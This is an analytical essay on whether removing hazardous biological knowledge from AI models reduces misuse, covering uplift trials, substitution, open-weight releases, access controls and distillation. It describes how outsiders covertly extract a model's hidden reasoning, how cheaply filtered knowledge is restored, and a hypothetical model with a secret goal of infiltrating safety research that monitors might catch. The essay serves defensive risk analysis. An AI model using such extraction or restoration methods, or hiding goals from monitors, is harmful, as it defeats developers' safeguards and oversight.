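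Removing knowledge from a model can, at most, eliminate the help that the model gives. Suppose 5% of novices would complete a task with the internet alone and 7% with both the internet and a model. Removing everything the model knows about the task would at best lower the rate to 5%, however far the model's test score fell.

Models may help more with planning. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, lists a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved people's results by a factor of 2.53 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 by a factor of 1.70. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials of these models were about acquiring biological weapons, and that the results were one reason it put stricter safeguards on Opus 4.

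A model's test scores can be a poor predictor of what people produce with it, as a trial of newer models shows. Reflection released Beam, an open-weight model, in November 2026. Beam scored 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, and Kimi K3 scored 60%. Both scores are far above 31%, which is already better than the median expert. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection then gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to plan the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, each using only one of the two models. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one Kimi user's score of 56 accounted for most of the difference.

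Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial is weak support for that conclusion because it had few participants and no comparison group that used only the internet. It also did not separate the effect of a model's knowledge from the effect of its refusals. In another test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. An average also understates the importance of the person who scored 56, because the danger comes from the rare user who can turn a model's answers into a workable plan.

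These trials tested novices, who may be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that organized groups can combine a model's information with their own skills and equipment. States may gain proportionally less because they already know so much, but a small improvement in a well-equipped program could matter more than a large one for someone working alone.

No published trial seems to have compared people using a model with hazardous knowledge removed to people using the original. Such a trial would also need a third group with only internet access. Until someone runs one, the claim that removal reduces the help people get is an inference from tests in which filtered models, working alone, answer questions poorly. That inference is reasonable for users who rely on the model's own knowledge, but weaker for users who can supply documents or who mainly need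 general reasoning about why an experiment failed.

### From less help to less harm

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to compare their number before and after a developer changes a model, so the available evidence is mostly expert judgment. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a future version of the laboratory trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected the risk to rise much less than novices' success, presumably because most ways of causing an outbreak do not depend on a novice using a chatbot. This forecast is about models becoming more helpful, so it does not establish how much harm would fall if one developer made one model less helpful.

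Whether removal reduces misuse depends partly on substitution, where people who cannot get help from one source turn to another. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 100 people who want to misuse AI would use a particular model. The developer removes some knowledge from it, which stops 30 of the 40 from misusing that model. Of those 30, 20 switch to another source and 10 give up.

| What happens | People |
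|---|---|
| Would never have used this model | 60 |
| Still get the help they want from it | 10 |
| Switch to another source | 20 |
| Give up | 10 |

The calculation is

100 × 0.40 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.67) ≈ 10

In a test of the model alone, removal would appear 75% effective, but it stops only 10% of the would-be misusers. If a better method stopped 36 of the 40 and two-thirds of those still switched to another source, the net number stopped would rise to only 12. With the original method, if only half of those it stopped could find another source, the net number would be 15.

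Counting people can understate the benefit, because a substitute may be worse. Suppose each of the 30 people would have a 2% chance of carrying out an attack with this model's help. After the removal, the 20 who switch to another source have a 1% chance each, and the 10 who give up have none. Expected attacks by this group fall from 0.6 to 0.2, and half of that reduction comes from the people who switched. Counting people can also overstate the benefit if the 10 other people who get past the removal are the most skilled. If each of them has a 10% chance, they account for one expected attack, more than twice the reduction of 0.4.

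If an open-weight model lacks written knowledge of pathogens, it currently looks easy for someone to download another that has it. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on its pathogen questions, and every one scored between 48.3% and 61%. They included gpt-oss-120b, even though OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from its training data.

The developers of the open-weight model Apertus justified releasing it by arguing that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. They examined whether an attacker could make a weapon at home using versions of the model altered to stop refusing requests. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that these versions gave recipes that looked realistic but lacked information an attacker would need, and added nothing to what is already on the web. The assessment left out biological and nuclear weapons, which the developers thought such an attacker could not make.

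Reflection also judged Beam by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. If each of ten successive models is 5% more helpful to an attacker than the one before, the last is 63% more helpful than the original baseline, although no developer added more than 5%. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recognizes this problem and recommends periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. The effects of removal can accumulate too. Removal may do little when one developer acts alone, but each further developer that removes the same knowledge leaves attackers fewer models to switch to.

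### What supporters and skeptics of removal disagree about

Supporters of removal argue that refusals are weak, and that a prompt that gets past them still cannot extract knowledge the model does not have. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

Skeptics reply that the user can provide the missing knowledge, or let the model search for it. O'Brien and colleagues confirmed part of this when their filtered models correctly answered questions using hazardous abstracts in the prompt. But the user then has to find the right papers and judge which are reliable, which novices are least able to do. A capable agent reduces this obstacle because it can do much of the searching and sorting itself.

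The two sides also disagree about open weights. Removal is one of the few protections that remain when someone downloads a model and runs it without filters. But in the cases researchers have estimated, the computing needed to restore filtered knowledge cost less than $100. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment*, argue that making the knowledge harder to recover is still worthwhile, even if it may not stop an attacker with unlimited resources, because most realistic attackers have limited resources.

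The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives a reason to doubt that removal will keep stopping less skilled users. It distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources like those of an AI developer. The protection might end once a professional team posts a restored copy that ordinary users can run. Restoring missing knowledge takes more work than disabling refusals because it requires suitable data, so fewer people may do it. Developers can also monitor the sites that host altered models, as the framework suggests.

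Removal may also help a developer make a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. If it depends on refusals, the developer has to show that people are unlikely to get past them. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Bruce Lee argues that robust removal would let the developer argue instead that the model is unable to cause the harm. He applies this to models that might cause harm on their own initiative. A model with a secret goal of infiltrating AI safety research could do less damage if it did not know where researchers discuss their work or what their tests look like. The model might work these things out, but he expects monitors to notice this more easily, as long as models still reason in readable text.

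The weak point is proving that the model lacks the knowledge, since failing to recover it does not show that it is gone. A developer might still be able to defend a narrower claim, such as that every attack the evaluators tried took at least a certain amount of data and computing to recover the knowledge. That would support a decision about ordinary users better than one about a hostile state.

Removal also takes help away from harmless users, including biologists who need the missing knowledge. A developer could offer those users a separate model that keeps that knowledge. This works if the developer hosts the model, but once its weights are public, anyone can use it.

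### How the setting changes the benefit

| Setting | How easily a misuser could switch | What removal adds | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for one product | Very easily, to a stronger general model | Little reduction in misuse, at little cost | Few misusers would choose this model |
| Open-weight release | Easily, if similar open models have the knowledge | Protection that remains without the company's filters | Someone may restore the knowledge and share the copy |
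| Leading hosted model | Less easily, if other models are weaker | A further barrier if prompts defeat refusals and filters | Some customers need the knowledge |
| Stolen weights | Hardly relevant, since the thief already has the model | Protection that remains when the company has lost control | The thief may have the skill and money to restore the knowledge |

A company can safely remove virology from a museum's visitor assistant, but perhaps only one of the 100 misusers in the earlier example would ever have tried that assistant. Even perfect removal could then prevent at most one case of misuse. Removal may still be worthwhile if the company is distilling a small model anyway, since the museum loses nothing.

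Removing knowledge from a leading model could prevent much more misuse than removing it from a weaker one, because a leading model has fewer equally good substitutes. This advantage may not last long, as open-weight models are only months behind. The leading model is also the one that vaccine researchers and security teams most want to use with its full capabilities, so its developer has more reason to control access than to remove the knowledge.

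### What developers do

OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and tested what an attacker could add to the model. According to the *gpt-oss* model card, OpenAI removed harmful material from the data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* reports that OpenAI also cut the amount of data it used from several biology datasets by about half.

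OpenAI then trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. Its internal safety group concluded that the result did not reach the company's High threshold in either area. The altered models did worse overall than o3 on OpenAI's own tests. On tests of biological risk, they were at most slightly better than the best existing open-weight models. The case for release therefore depended on the model staying below the threshold even after this training, and on similar models already being available, rather than on the filter having worked.

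Developers of biological models have relied more directly on filtering, although fine-tuning can undo it with few resources. Besides Evo 2, an example is ESM3-open, a public protein model whose developers left a large set of viral proteins out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that the omission made ESM3-open substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little loss on other proteins. The paper cites research that Anthropic published in August 2025 as evidence that filtering can be similarly selective in language models.

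Not every developer filters training data for particular dangers. Reflection removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from Beam's training data but postponed filters for specific harms until future models. It relied on safety training to make Beam refuse dangerous requests. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release can reveal a problem while the developer can still act on it, but it does not remove the knowledge from the weights.

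Anthropic's leading models are an example of controlling access to knowledge without removing it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programs.

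When the company launched the first pair in June, it explained that if a request to Fable 5 touched on certain topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. Fable's failure to answer a dangerous question is therefore no evidence that the underlying model lacks the knowledge.

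For a hosted service, this arrangement has advantages over removal. Anthropic can adjust the safeguards without retraining the model, and approved biologists do not have to accept a less capable one. But the arrangement depends on Anthropic judging requests and applicants correctly and keeping the weights secure, because the safeguards would not apply to a stolen copy.

### When outsiders distil a model

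An outsider can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without stealing its weights, by sending it many prompts and training another model on the answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, calls this adversarial distillation when someone does it covertly or against the developer's terms. The Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* warns that the copy can have the original's core abilities without its safety measures.

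The model's written reasoning is especially valuable to the outsider because it contains the steps that lead to an answer. Companies usually hide the full reasoning, so distillers look for indirect ways to get it. They may ask the model to explain its solution to a hard scientific problem, correct a chain of reasoning they supply, or grade another model's answer and explain the grade. Honest users make the same requests, so this kind of distillation is hard to detect.

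Removing hazardous knowledge from the hosted model would keep an outsider from collecting that knowledge in its answers, but the outsider may want other abilities. The Forum lists scientific reasoning, coding and general problem-solving among the usual targets. An outsider whose own model had already learned virology in pretraining could train it on the hosted model's harmless mathematics and programming answers. The copied reasoning might make the outsider's model better at applying its knowledge of virology. The improvement might be limited, because in the distillation experiments described earlier, less ability carried over from one subject to another when the teacher and student came from different base models.

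Outsiders normally see the teacher's text but not its full probabilities, so they cannot easily exploit the leakage that gave "York" a 12% probability in the museum example. They can still collect anything the model writes. Anthropic tried to limit this by having Fable 5 pass some distillation requests to Opus 4.8, just as it passed on dangerous requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Each successful copy gives misusers another model to switch to, which reduces the benefit of the original developer's removal or access controls.

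### Capability control as a goal apart from alignment

Developers usually train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests in the same process, called alignment. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should treat capability control, which limits a model's dangerous abilities, as a separate goal. They define alignment as making a model follow human intentions and values, which depends heavily on context. An explanation that is appropriate in a lesson may be illegal elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by presenting harmful requests as educational. Capability control sets limits that hold in every context. For example, the researchers think a model should never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal.

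Siddiqui and colleagues argue that removal would be useful even for a perfectly aligned model, because whether the model should refuse depends on context, and a user can lie about the context. They also suspect that most of the performance that models lose in safety training is due to limits on abilities rather than alignment itself. This conjecture is hard to test because developers do both kinds of training together.

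They define capability control more broadly than removal, to cover filtering training data, changing the model's weights, and placing filters or permissions around the finished system. They consider controlling the training data the strongest defense for open-weight models, but prefer filters around the system when a model could assemble dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge.

The argument is persuasive for an ability that no legitimate user needs, but it is harder to apply to most of the knowledge in this field, as Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge when they discuss virology and vaccines. Anthropic gives some organizations abilities in biology and cybersecurity that it withholds from the public. A limit that applied to everyone would protect against an applicant who deceives the company, but it would also deny those abilities to the laboratories and security teams that the verification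 programs are meant to serve.
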